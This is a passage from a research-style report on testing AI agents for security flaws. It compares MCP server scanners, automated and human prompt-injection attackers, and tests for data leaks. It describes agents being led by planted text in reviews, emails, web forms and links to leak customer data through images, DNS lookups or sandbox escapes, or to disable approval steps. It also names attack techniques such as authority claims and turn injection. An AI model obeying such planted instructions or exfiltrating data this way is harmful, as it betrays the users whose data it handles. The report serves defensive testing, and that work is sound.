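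ToFu found 253 flaws in 118 of the 273 servers (43 percent) after Ananto and colleagues removed false alarms and duplicates. VIPER-MCP found only one flaw per 376 repositories. Most of this gap probably comes from what the two programs count as a flaw. VIPER-MCP looks for three kinds and requires a complete attack through an agent. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on the same 273 servers, it confirmed exploits in 11. ToFu checks for a wider range of flaws. Of the 253 it found, 173 were tools that copied unsafe text into their output or logs, which usually does harm only if something else later interprets that text. Only three let an attacker inject operating-system commands.

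VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of 130 vulnerable servers, compared with 47 and 35 for two other scanners. But 67 of the 130 were in the test because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, a miss rate of 16 percent rather than the published 7.7 percent. That is still a good result for a program that takes an average of 15 minutes per server.

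ToFu is faster, and it found 231 of its 253 flaws within one minute of testing per tool. Getting tools to run was a bigger problem than speed. About 63 percent of the servers that other scanners flagged and ToFu didn't either failed to start or rejected every input before the tool's main code ran, often because a login was missing. A single run also misses some suspected flaws. Three identical runs each produced about 430, but only 342 appeared in all three. Four servers affected the test machine, including one that deleted files outside its own folder, so the shop should run such tests on a copy of its systems.

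Padilla tested live servers on the public internet instead of downloaded code. Of the 414 servers, 91.8 percent had no login based on OAuth, the standard that MCP recommends but doesn't require. The tests found 68 reportable flaws. Some of the evidence was indirect. One server normally responded in 0.3 seconds but took 11.9 seconds when asked to contact an internal address, which suggests that it tried to connect. A program can easily measure that delay, but network problems could also cause it.

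Other fuzzers look for different failures. *ToolFuzz* has a model write requests from a tool's documentation and reports when an agent gets errors or wrong answers. Across 67 tools, it found over 20 times as many documentation problems as simpler prompting methods, according to *PALADIN* (2025). But Ananto and colleagues report that in ToolFuzz's own evaluation, 46 percent of its reports of wrong answers were false. A judge model decides whether an answer is wrong, which is much harder to verify than a runtime error. AgentDoS, described in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looks for requests that make an agent use up its resources. It found 36 new flaws in 16 of 20 agents. Most of these fuzzers focus on one tool at a time, but *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that involve several.

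Confirmed fixes are harder to count than confirmed flaws. AgentFuzz's findings had received 23 CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and VIPER-MCP's had received 67, but a CVE number doesn't mean that anyone has repaired the software. Padilla reports that nine servers with critical flaws had been repaired or shut down by the next scan three days later, but doesn't say how many were repaired. In one case from Zha and colleagues, the maintainers of a widely used browser tool first ruled a finding out of scope. The unsafe behaviour was later patched, so a tester who counted only accepted reports would have wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm.

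### Poisoned tool descriptions

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a courier company's MCP server to track parcels. The model reads the tracking tool's description to decide when and how to use the tool. If the description is poisoned, meaning it contains a malicious instruction such as including the customer's full profile with every request, the model may comply and send the courier private data it doesn't need. A poisoned tool description differs from instructions in retrieved content because the model reads it before calling any tool.

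The courier could also supply a harmless description and change it after the shop approves the connection, which researchers call a "rug pull". As with the connectors PromptArmor tracked, a program can detect the change more easily than it can judge whether the change is malicious, since a courier may have a good reason to ask for a postcode.

Early scanners caught few malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test with 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected only four, all with poisoned descriptions. Scanners may have improved since, but one that reads only descriptions can't find an ordinary programming error in a server with an honest description.

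Sun and colleagues found this problem in Cisco's MCP scanner, which uses a judge model to assess tool descriptions and other server details. The scanner missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and flagged 32 of the 130 clean ones, often because their tools were powerful rather than faulty. At those error rates, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags when few servers are vulnerable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cisco because its scanner also checks for other problems, such as breaches of security policy.

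ToFu checks whether a tool's code matches its description. This works well when an honest developer has promised something and forgotten to enforce it, but less well against a dishonest developer, who can write a description that permits the harmful behaviour. For example, if the description of the courier's tool openly says that it requires the full profile, the code can receive the profile without violating the description.

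### Two platform flaws disclosed in July 2026

A permission scan lists what each user and agent is allowed to do and flags excessive permissions. Two disclosures from July 2026 show what such a scan can miss.

Google's Dialogflow CX lets developers attach short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to their chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reports that Google ran the Code Blocks of all the chatbots in a customer's project in one shared environment, where they could overwrite a system file. Someone with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take control of every chatbot in the project that used Code Blocks, read its conversations and make it ask users for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, and the customer's logs wouldn't show what had happened. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis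 knew of no attacks that had used it.

A scan of the customer's account could have listed everyone with the edit permission, but it couldn't have shown that this permission gave control over other chatbots, because the shared environment belonged to Google and customers couldn't inspect it. Google could have tested for the problem automatically by having one chatbot's Code Block try to change a system file and then checking whether a second chatbot was affected. The result would be clear, but someone first has to decide to test whether the chatbots are isolated from one another.

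The second flaw was in ChatGPT's workspace agent builder, which lets people create an agent by describing it. Zenity Labs found that a link could contain instructions that the builder carried out as soon as a logged-in user opened the link. The researchers' link created an agent with access to accounts the user had already connected, turned off the approval step for sending email, and scheduled the agent to check the inbox every five minutes for further instructions. The builder was a confused deputy, because it used the victim's authority to carry out the instructions of whoever had written the link. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it in June.

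Before the attack, a permission scan would probably have found nothing wrong. The user was allowed to connect those accounts, and actions such as sending email required approval by default. Afterwards, a scan might have detected a new agent that could act without approval, but by then the agent could already have sent out private data.

A test for cross-site request forgery would have had a better chance. In that attack, a link or web page makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user didn't intend. A program could open the builder through a link containing a harmless instruction and check whether a new agent appeared. It could also ask the builder to turn off its approval step, but a person would have to interpret the result, because some users may want to change their approval settings in plain language. The program could do this itself only after OpenAI had decided which settings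 should require a separate confirmation.

### Calls that are allowed but inappropriate

Ananto and colleagues describe a similar problem with a tool that runs scripts on Apple computers. VIPER-MCP got the tool to read a system file, and its judge counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because the tool is meant to run scripts. Four of the 11 exploits that VIPER-MCP confirmed on the 273 servers were in tools designed to run code or commands. Sun and colleagues' own rules exclude such tools, so the objection to counting them seems fair, even though it comes from the makers of a rival program. But a script runner is dangerous if a stranger's email can reach it, and the lack of a report from ToFu would then be misleading.

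Selecting checks based on what an argument is for helps a program avoid some of these mistakes. When Ananto and colleagues instead applied all 74 checks to every tool, ToFu produced more than twice as many reports, and over 90 percent of those on newly flagged tools were false. Even with selected checks, people had to read the code and work out each server's purpose to decide which of the 508 suspected flaws were real.

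The shop's permissions leave the same gap, even before considering company policy. A clerk may open any customer's profile, so the code would presumably let a clerk look up a former partner. A program could flag every profile a clerk opens without a complaint on file, but it would also flag clerks helping customers over the phone, and the logged `get_profile` call would look the same in both cases.

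## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

An indirect prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text. The same instruction may fail in one wording and succeed in another, so most of the work is finding a wording that succeeds. A program can do this alone once someone has given it a goal and a place to put the text. It is unclear whether programs do this better than people, because the two main comparisons seem to disagree.

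### The attack loop

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a product review can get the invented shop's assistant to create a voucher. An automated attack repeats five steps:

1. A language model writes a review that contains the instruction.
2. The program puts the review where `read_reviews` will return it.
3. A simulated shopper asks about the product, and the assistant reads the reviews and responds.
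4. Code checks the shop's records for a new voucher.
5. The program reports the outcome to the model that writes the reviews, which revises the text.

Human testers work in much the same way, and *The Attacker Moves Second* describes human and automated attacks as versions of the same loop. The feedback in the last step helps the attacker. When Wallace and colleagues had a model attack one of OpenAI's models, it succeeded more often if it could see the result of each try than if it made the same number of independent tries. The gap was largest when it had many tries.

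If the first 50 reviews all fail to produce a voucher, a yes-or-no score doesn't show which came closest. Many programs therefore use a finer score, such as a critic model's rating from 1 to 10. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measure how far the agent gets along the sequence of tool calls that the attack needs. At the shop, a review that got the assistant to open a customer's profile but not to email it would outscore one that the assistant ignored. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their program succeeded 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the best automated alternative they tried. But someone has to give the program the harmful sequence of calls in advance, not just a goal.

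### Four ways to search for a wording

Automated attackers differ mainly in how they choose the next text to try.

| Method | How it chooses the next text | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level optimisation | swaps individual tokens and keeps swaps that make compliance more likely | probabilities, and sometimes the model's internal numbers |
| Tree search | has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far and drops the rest | replies and tool calls |
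| Reinforcement learning | trains the attacking model itself on what succeeded | a very large number of practice runs |
| Taxonomy-guided search | works through a list of techniques and reworks the failures | replies and the outcome of each attempt |

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a simple token-level attack in which a program adds random tokens to the planted instruction, keeps them if the probability of success rises, and otherwise replaces them with others. A better-known version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to pick promising token swaps. The result is usually a readable instruction surrounded by gibberish.

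Tree search produces attacks written in ordinary sentences. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes several attacks and several revisions of each. The program keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats the process. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses a similar search that keeps a pool of past attempts, deliberately varied in length and content, and has a model improve on a selection of them.

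Most automated searches for these attacks start from scratch in each new scenario. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a program that records what worked after each round of attacks, on which models and for which tasks, and uses the relevant records in later attacks. With about ten tries per scenario, it succeeded in 16 of 21 test scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 against GPT-5.1 and 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

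Reinforcement learning stores the attacker's experience in the model itself. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve together. In each round, the training software picks a task, a defending model, a goal and a place for the planted text. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits its best one. It earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red began with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and only later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, which is more than most companies can afford.

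AutoPI, a program by Damianakis and Psounis, needs no training. It uses PIAtlas, a catalogue that divides 34 techniques for writing an injection into 132 narrower ones. Some techniques give the text a false source, for example by imitating a system message, and others apply social pressure, disguise the text or present the request as fiction. AutoPI writes one injection for each of the 132 narrower techniques, then revises the ones that fail.

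### Older methods against agents that use tools

Researchers devised GCG and TAP to get harmful text out of chatbots. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* adapts both to AgentDojo, where an attack has to cause a particular tool call, and tests them in 80 scenarios. GCG tried 256 replacements in each of 800 steps, or about 205,000 per attack. For TAP, GPT-5 wrote the texts, and the settings allowed only about a hundred per attack.

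TAP did much better than GCG. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best version of TAP succeeded in 45.2 percent of runs, compared with 24.1 percent for the best version of GCG. Access to the model's internal numbers also helped GCG little. A version that made random swaps instead of calculated ones succeeded about 33 percent of the time on two groups of tasks, compared with 25 percent for the original.

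Gibberish optimised on an open model mostly failed when used on commercial ones. Even attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though one version reached 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

TAP could attack GPT-5 directly. Its reusable attacks, designed to work across many tasks, succeeded in 4.7 percent of runs, and attacks tailored to a single scenario succeeded in 4.5 percent. But over four independent searches, the reusable attacks broke 30 percent of the scenarios at least once, while the tailored ones broke only about 14 percent. Attackers with similar success rates per run can therefore differ twofold in how many scenarios they break.

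The choice of attacking model mattered even more. When GPT-5-mini wrote the reusable attacks instead of GPT-5, their success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent. Safety training also led some attacking models to refuse the task and others to write injections that warned the target not to trust them. The researchers roughly halved these problems by presenting the task as a defensive security test and giving refusals low scores.

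The kind of attack that worked also depended on the target model. A plain claim of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. Such claims mostly failed on GPT-5, where the successful attacks made the harmful action look like part of the user's task. A tester who practises only on a weak model may learn tricks that don't work on a strong one.

### People and a search program on the same scenarios

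*The Attacker Moves Second* compared its search program with people in October 2025. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the comparison covers 29 scenarios that both they and the program attacked. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task, a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, and a published defence. The program broke 20 of the 29 scenarios with up to 800 queries each, while the contestants between them broke all 29.

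On a larger set of 80 scenarios, the search program succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent of them, while the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo never worked. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, the program succeeded in 96 percent and the fixed attack in 5 percent.

But many people attempted each scenario, while the program had only one run at it. Even if each of 100 entrants had only a 5 percent chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied widely from run to run. More queries within a single run would probably have helped less, since most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

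Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75 percent of them, and the other two broke fewer than the program did. With 29 scenarios, the program's 69 percent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the best person's lead of six points could easily be chance. People also chose how much effort to spend on each scenario.

The perfect human score also seems inconsistent with some of the detailed results. The reported human success rate on one challenge against GPT-5 is 0.0 percent, with and without a defence. Rounding could explain this, or the detailed tables may use the contest's stricter rule, which also required the agent to finish the user's task.

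### The public competition on hidden instructions

The human attacks in the GPT-Red comparison come from a separate, larger competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It ran for three weeks and had $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. Participants could see the conversation up to the planted text, knew exactly which harmful action to cause, and could test a draft as often as they liked before submitting it.

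Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and in 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Counted by scenario, the success rates are much higher, as people eventually broke all 37 scenarios in the main competition on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 of the 37 on Claude Opus 4.5. PIMiner's 16 out of 21 on Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show that it beat the human entrants, because it is the share of scenarios broken within about ten tries, while the human 8.5 percent is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

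For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of working attacks by the end. However, they often reused the same ideas. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person submitted all the successful versions. Attacks from a crowd can also lack variety, and a few skilled entrants may account for much of what human attackers achieved.

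Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tests several models would therefore learn more from attacks that break the strongest one.

### GPT-Red against the human entries

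In their July 2026 comparison, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from this competition and had models replace the human-written text with their own attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entries with a single attack and no access to the target, and considerably better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 first. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the human entries.

Repeated access explains part of this result, but the competition's participants could also test their drafts. More importantly, GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its second main wave, so participants had less time to study it than the other models. If the human entries included attacks written for weaker models, many would have failed on GPT-5.1 for that reason. Even an attack that has worked on a model often fails when rerun, which would lower the score of human attacks from an earlier event. GPT-Red,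 by contrast, tailored each attack to its target model.

| | *The Attacker Moves Second* | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Automated attacker | a search program, with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the text | GPT-Red, trained by self-play |
| Targets | several models, each with a defence | GPT-5.1 |
| Human side | everyone who tried, counted together | entries from the competition, averaged |
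| Program's budget | one run of up to 800 queries per scenario | repeated queries, after a very large training run |
| Program's access | the target's replies and tool calls, and some defences' scores | test runs of each draft against the target |
| Goals and insertion points | given | given |
| Scoring | code checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved | average success rate in the competition's scenarios |
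| Result | people 100%, program 69% | GPT-Red well ahead of people |

The two results are consistent because one pools the successes of many people and the other averages them. Suppose ten people each attack the same ten scenarios, and each person breaks a different one. Together they break 100 percent of the scenarios, but their average is 10 percent. A program that breaks six of the ten does worse than the group combined but better than its average member.

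GPT-Red also came nine months after the earlier search program and had far more training, so it may just be a better attacker. It also worked outside such benchmarks, including against a real AI-run vending machine. Most plausibly, the best programs now write better injections than a typical skilled person when both know the goal and where the text will go. There is much less evidence about whether they beat the best people, or the combined efforts of a large crowd.

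### Whether programs find new kinds of injection

Both comparisons supplied the goal and the insertion point, so neither tested whether a program could find a new route into an application. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not explore.

Their best example of a discovery is the attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. They say it was novel when GPT-Red found it, and note that Ye and colleagues discovered it independently. But people had used a version of it in the public competition, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red may well have found the attack without help. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't be evidence that programs explore further than people do, because people already knew about the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*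 reports that its search program produced no strategy that seemed completely new.

Automated attackers also use techniques that people discovered. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the public competition. Gray Swan trained Shade partly on techniques from its contests, so if Shade outperformed people, its success would be partly due to earlier human work. Shade is no less useful for testing products as a result, but it is harder to predict what would happen to automated testing if people stopped finding new techniques.

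### Why a high success rate can hide a narrow attacker

Suppose an attack program succeeds in 80 of the shop's 100 test scenarios, always by claiming to be a manager. The developers train the assistant to ignore such claims, and the program's success rate falls to zero. They might think the assistant is safe, though nobody has tested whether it obeys instructions written in French.

Damianakis and Psounis measured this kind of narrowness. They ran AutoPI and three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, and labelled the techniques in every attacker's successful injections. At equal computing cost, the results were:

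| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |

The two rival programs had longer runs, which favours their technique counts. The fourth program, AutoDojo, reached 21 techniques but doesn't support AgentDojo's largest group of tasks.

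Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's catalogue search, but over 99 percent of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI broke one travel scenario by writing the whole instruction in French, and none of its three rivals succeeded by changing the language. When AutoPI only refined AgentDojo's standard attack instead of working through the catalogue, it too broke more scenarios with fewer techniques.

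Scoring AutoPI with the catalogue it uses to write its attacks is somewhat circular. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the finished texts without regard to the techniques each program was meant to use, and they also compared the texts with a numerical measure of difference that ignores the catalogue. On that measure, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios, but AutoPI led in those where the standard attack had failed. AutoPI's lead in the number of techniques also shrank when they compared 98 successes from each program, with AutoPI averaging 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. The difference in variety is probably real, but smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

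A strong attacker limited to one technique may succeed in more scenarios with some techniques than with others. A real attacker can choose the most successful technique, so a model is no safer than its result against that one. A test that leaves it out will overstate the model's robustness, even if the test's attacker is otherwise unrestricted.

In Google's Gemini 4 report, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 percent of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to "turn injection", a way of faking the structure of a conversation, it broke the model in 64 percent. The general attacker could have chosen turn injection every time, so it presumably used too many attempts on weaker techniques. A company that relied on the general test would have concluded that the model resisted attack in 60 percent of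 scenarios, although it resisted this one known technique in only 36 percent.

### How robust current models are

Newer models resist these attacks much better, though the published figures depend heavily on the attacker, the number of attempts and what counts as a success.

| Target | Attack | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | repeated queries to the target | under 4%, averaged across attempts |
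| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AutoPI and three rivals | 30 to 601 attempts, depending on the attacker | at most 6.2% of scenarios |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's attacker, turn injection only | 150 attempts | 64% of scenarios |

The result for GPT-5.6 is encouraging because GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on scenarios and successful attacks excluded from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of these, depending on the group. Those attacks were unusually strong, and the tests left out the extra protections in OpenAI's products. A different attacker of similar strength would be a better check than another run of GPT-Red.

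The best attacker broke 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's standard attack had already broken four of them on the first try, so hundreds of adaptive attempts added only two. That could mean Haiku 5.5 is very robust or that the attackers were too weak. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, wrote AutoPI's injections, and the experiment with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini showed how much using a stronger model to write them can matter. Cost kept Damianakis and Psounis from attacking the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

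Complete products can be more vulnerable than these figures suggest. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports tests of two coding agents with 30 injections hidden in emails, files and web pages. Seven succeeded against OpenAI's Codex (23.3 percent) and five against Anthropic's Claude Code (16.7 percent). The study's main experiments used older models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer versions of both products may do better. With only 30 cases, the difference between the two agents could be due to chance.

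### What would settle the comparison

A fair contest would give people and programs the same new scenarios, so that neither could rely on published solutions. They would attack the same models, get the same feedback and have the same budget. Money might be the fairest limit, because equal numbers of attempts would favour people, who think longer about each one, and equal time would favour programs. AutoPI's catalogue search made 305,400 attempts in 96 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $290, which would pay a skilled tester for a few hours at most.

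The organisers should compare the best person with the best program, and a team of 50 people with 50 independent runs. They should also report how many scenarios each side broke and how many techniques it used. A few hundred scenarios would be enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, but 29 are too few to do this reliably. To learn why one side won, the organisers would have to change one condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method for doing this, drawing on a study of 14 models.

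In one part of the contest, each side should get a working application, like the shop's assistant, and decide for itself what harm to attempt and where to plant the text. Some programs already search for goals and paths as well as wordings, so they could take part. A third group, made up of people working with AI tools, would show whether a person still adds anything to a program, which matters more to most companies than which side wins on its own.

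Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. If they let programs enter under the same rules as people, they could run most of this experiment with little extra effort, and each round would show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

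## Leaks of private, cross-user and training data

Attackers often plant instructions to steal data, but an application can also leak data when nobody has planted anything. The invented shop could leak a customer's address in three ways. A planted email could get the assistant to send the address to a stranger while a clerk with access to it is logged in. Another customer could ask about a parcel and receive the address in the reply. Or the shop could train its model on old customer emails, and the model could later repeat the address to anyone who asks the right question. A test for one of these leaks will usually miss the others.

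| Leak | Where the data is | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Data the current user may see but an outsider may not | in the user's own session | plant a secret and watch everything that leaves |
| Another user's data | in a shared database, memory or cache | plant a secret in one account and look for it from another |
| Data memorised in training | in the model itself | plant a secret before training, or compare the model's output with known text |

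### How data gets out

When a clerk is logged in, the assistant is supposed to read customers' profiles, so a permission check on `get_profile` won't stop the theft. The attacker only needs a way to get the data out.

The simplest way to get the data out is to have the model send it in a message to an outside address. The model can also put the data in the web address of a link or an image. The user has to click a link, but an image loads automatically. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces the image technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Many developers now remove links and images that point to unapproved sites.

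Data can get past such filters through name lookups. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and the query goes to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. If the attacker owns `attacker.example`, a lookup of `12-mill-lane.attacker.example` sends the attacker the customer's street address, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

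### Planted secrets and a monitored network

To test for all of these routes at once, the tester copies the shop's systems and puts a different random marker in each private field of the copy, such as a customer's profile, an order or a staff note. The tester also sets up an outside server, with its own domain and name server, that logs every request and lookup. A program then runs the attacks and searches the log for the markers. Each marker it finds identifies a field that leaked, such as the staff note.

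An attack may encode the secret or split it between several requests. The program can search for common encodings, and it can also run the same attack repeatedly with two different secrets and compare what the assistant sends out. Suppose an attack tells the assistant to load an outside image only if a customer has spent more than $1,000. No marker appears in the log, but if the image loads in 18 of 20 runs for a customer above that amount and 1 of 20 for a customer below it, the assistant is leaking information about the customer's spending.

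The program also needs a list of permitted recipients, since a customer's own address in an email to that customer isn't a leak. With that list, it can judge the results without a person.

### SalesBleed

Zenity disclosed a leak of this kind, called SalesBleed, in September 2026. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an attacker could plant instructions in a public web form whose entries go straight into a company's customer database. When an agent later processed the entry, it followed the instructions, looked up company names and deal sizes, and sent them out through DNS. This evaded a Salesforce control that removed links to untrusted sites. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click anything. Zenity reported the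 problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

A test that checked only the agent's replies could have missed this leak, while a name server that logged lookups would have recorded it. Poireault explains how the attack worked but doesn't say whether a person or a program found it.

More is known about how researchers discovered ForcedLeak, an Agentforce leak from a year earlier that began with the same kind of web form. According to Dataconomy (2025), they first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that it would respond to requests unrelated to sales. They also found that one domain on Salesforce's approved list had expired, so an attacker could register it and receive data there. A program can easily check whether any approved domain has expired, but someone first has to see that the list could be a weakness.

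Between those two disclosures, Capsule Security found that attackers could steal data through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Researchers therefore reported leaks through Agentforce's public forms three times in about a year. After the first report, a program could have tested the form with every known way of sending data out, and repeated the tests after each update, without needing a new idea about where to attack.

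### ReLeak

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and documents. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products. In all three, the attacker sends an email that the victim never has to open. Copilot retrieves it while answering an ordinary work question and follows the instructions inside. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three exits:

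| Exit | How the data left | Microsoft's fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put data in an image's web address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when it fetched the image | 15 November |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data, and Microsoft's background processing sent it out | 11 November |
| Code | Copilot ran Python code that escaped the sandbox's network restrictions | 17 September |

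AI agents did much of the testing. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that Cato's researchers used agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. Automated attackers use the same loop to find a working injection, but here people chose the direction. It isn't clear whether a person or an agent first thought of each route for getting data out.

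The researchers also had earlier leaks to work from. The same team had disclosed EchoLeak in 2025, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes as data theft from Copilot through a single crafted email. The use of an image to send data out resembles a method used in SearchLeak, a Copilot leak that required a click. The Next Web notes that SearchLeak relied on types of web vulnerability that security teams already understood well. A program could therefore look for similar leaks by checking for known web flaws. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that people found another Copilot leak, CoSnitch, by repeatedly asking the assistant about itself.

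Many automated tests would have missed the leak through the file. Antipov reports that the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A program that stopped monitoring when Copilot replied would have recorded a failed attack. The customer's network monitor would also have missed the leak, because the data left from Microsoft's servers. The tester's outside server would have caught it if it kept listening. Waiting ten minutes for each attempt needn't slow the test down, since thousands can run at once if each has its own marker.

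The leak through the code sandbox contradicted Microsoft's promise in its documentation that the sandbox allowed no network traffic in or out. A program can test this directly by running code in the sandbox that tries to contact an outside server. Cato knew of no customers harmed by any of the three leaks.

### GPT-Red's ten data-theft tasks

OpenAI has tested how much an attacking model's training matters for data theft. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI had trained from GPT-5.5, ten data-theft tasks that they had kept out of its training. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could choose which task to attack next and apply what it had learned from earlier attempts. For comparison, the original GPT-5.5 attacked the same tasks with the same software. Each attacker had three independent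 runs.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks as it used more tokens. Ten tasks and three runs are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and no people attacked the same tasks. But the pattern suggests that when a company tests with an ordinary model and the model stops finding leaks, there may still be leaks that it isn't capable of finding.

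GPT-Red can also hide instructions in pictures. In one training environment, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a fake web address where the stolen data should be sent. A filter that reads only text would miss this, but a test that plants a secret and checks whether it gets out would still detect the leak, however the instruction got in.

### The two-account test

Data leaked between two customers of the shop may never leave the application, so the tester checks what each customer receives instead of watching the network. The tester creates two ordinary accounts, Ann's and Ben's, and plants a marker in Ann's data. Ben then asks for Ann's orders, asks vague questions that might retrieve them, and gives Ann's order number as his own. If the marker appears in anything Ben receives, the application has leaked Ann's data. The tester also has Ann ask for her own data, because if she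 can't get it either, Ben's failure may only mean that the search is broken.

With markers in five places, ten questions for each, both directions and 20 repetitions, the test takes 2,000 runs, or less than six hours at ten seconds a run. A program can judge every result, because neither Ann nor Ben should ever see the other's marker. Real accounts can be harder to judge. A husband and wife might share an order history, and the shop would have to decide what each may see.

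*Would you like an IDOR with that?* (Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, 2025) describes a flaw that this test would have caught in McHire, a site where a chatbot screens applicants for jobs at McDonald's. After getting in with the password "123456", Carroll and Curry noticed that a request for an applicant's record contained an ID number of about 64 million. When they lowered the number, they got other applicants' contact details and chats. People found this flaw, but trying the next number is one of the easiest attacks to automate.

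### Retrieval, memory and caches

Applications mostly mix up users' data where they store it together. For example, many cut their documents into short passages and copy them into a search index. When a user asks a question, the application fetches the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model. The index returns the same passages to anyone who asks the same question, unless the application also filters them by user. The permissions on the original folder don't automatically apply to the copies, so someone who has lost access to the folder may still get answers from it. The tester should repeat the two-account test after removing a user's access.

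Connections between applications can have the same problem. In June 2025 Asana, which makes software for managing work, took its new MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers.

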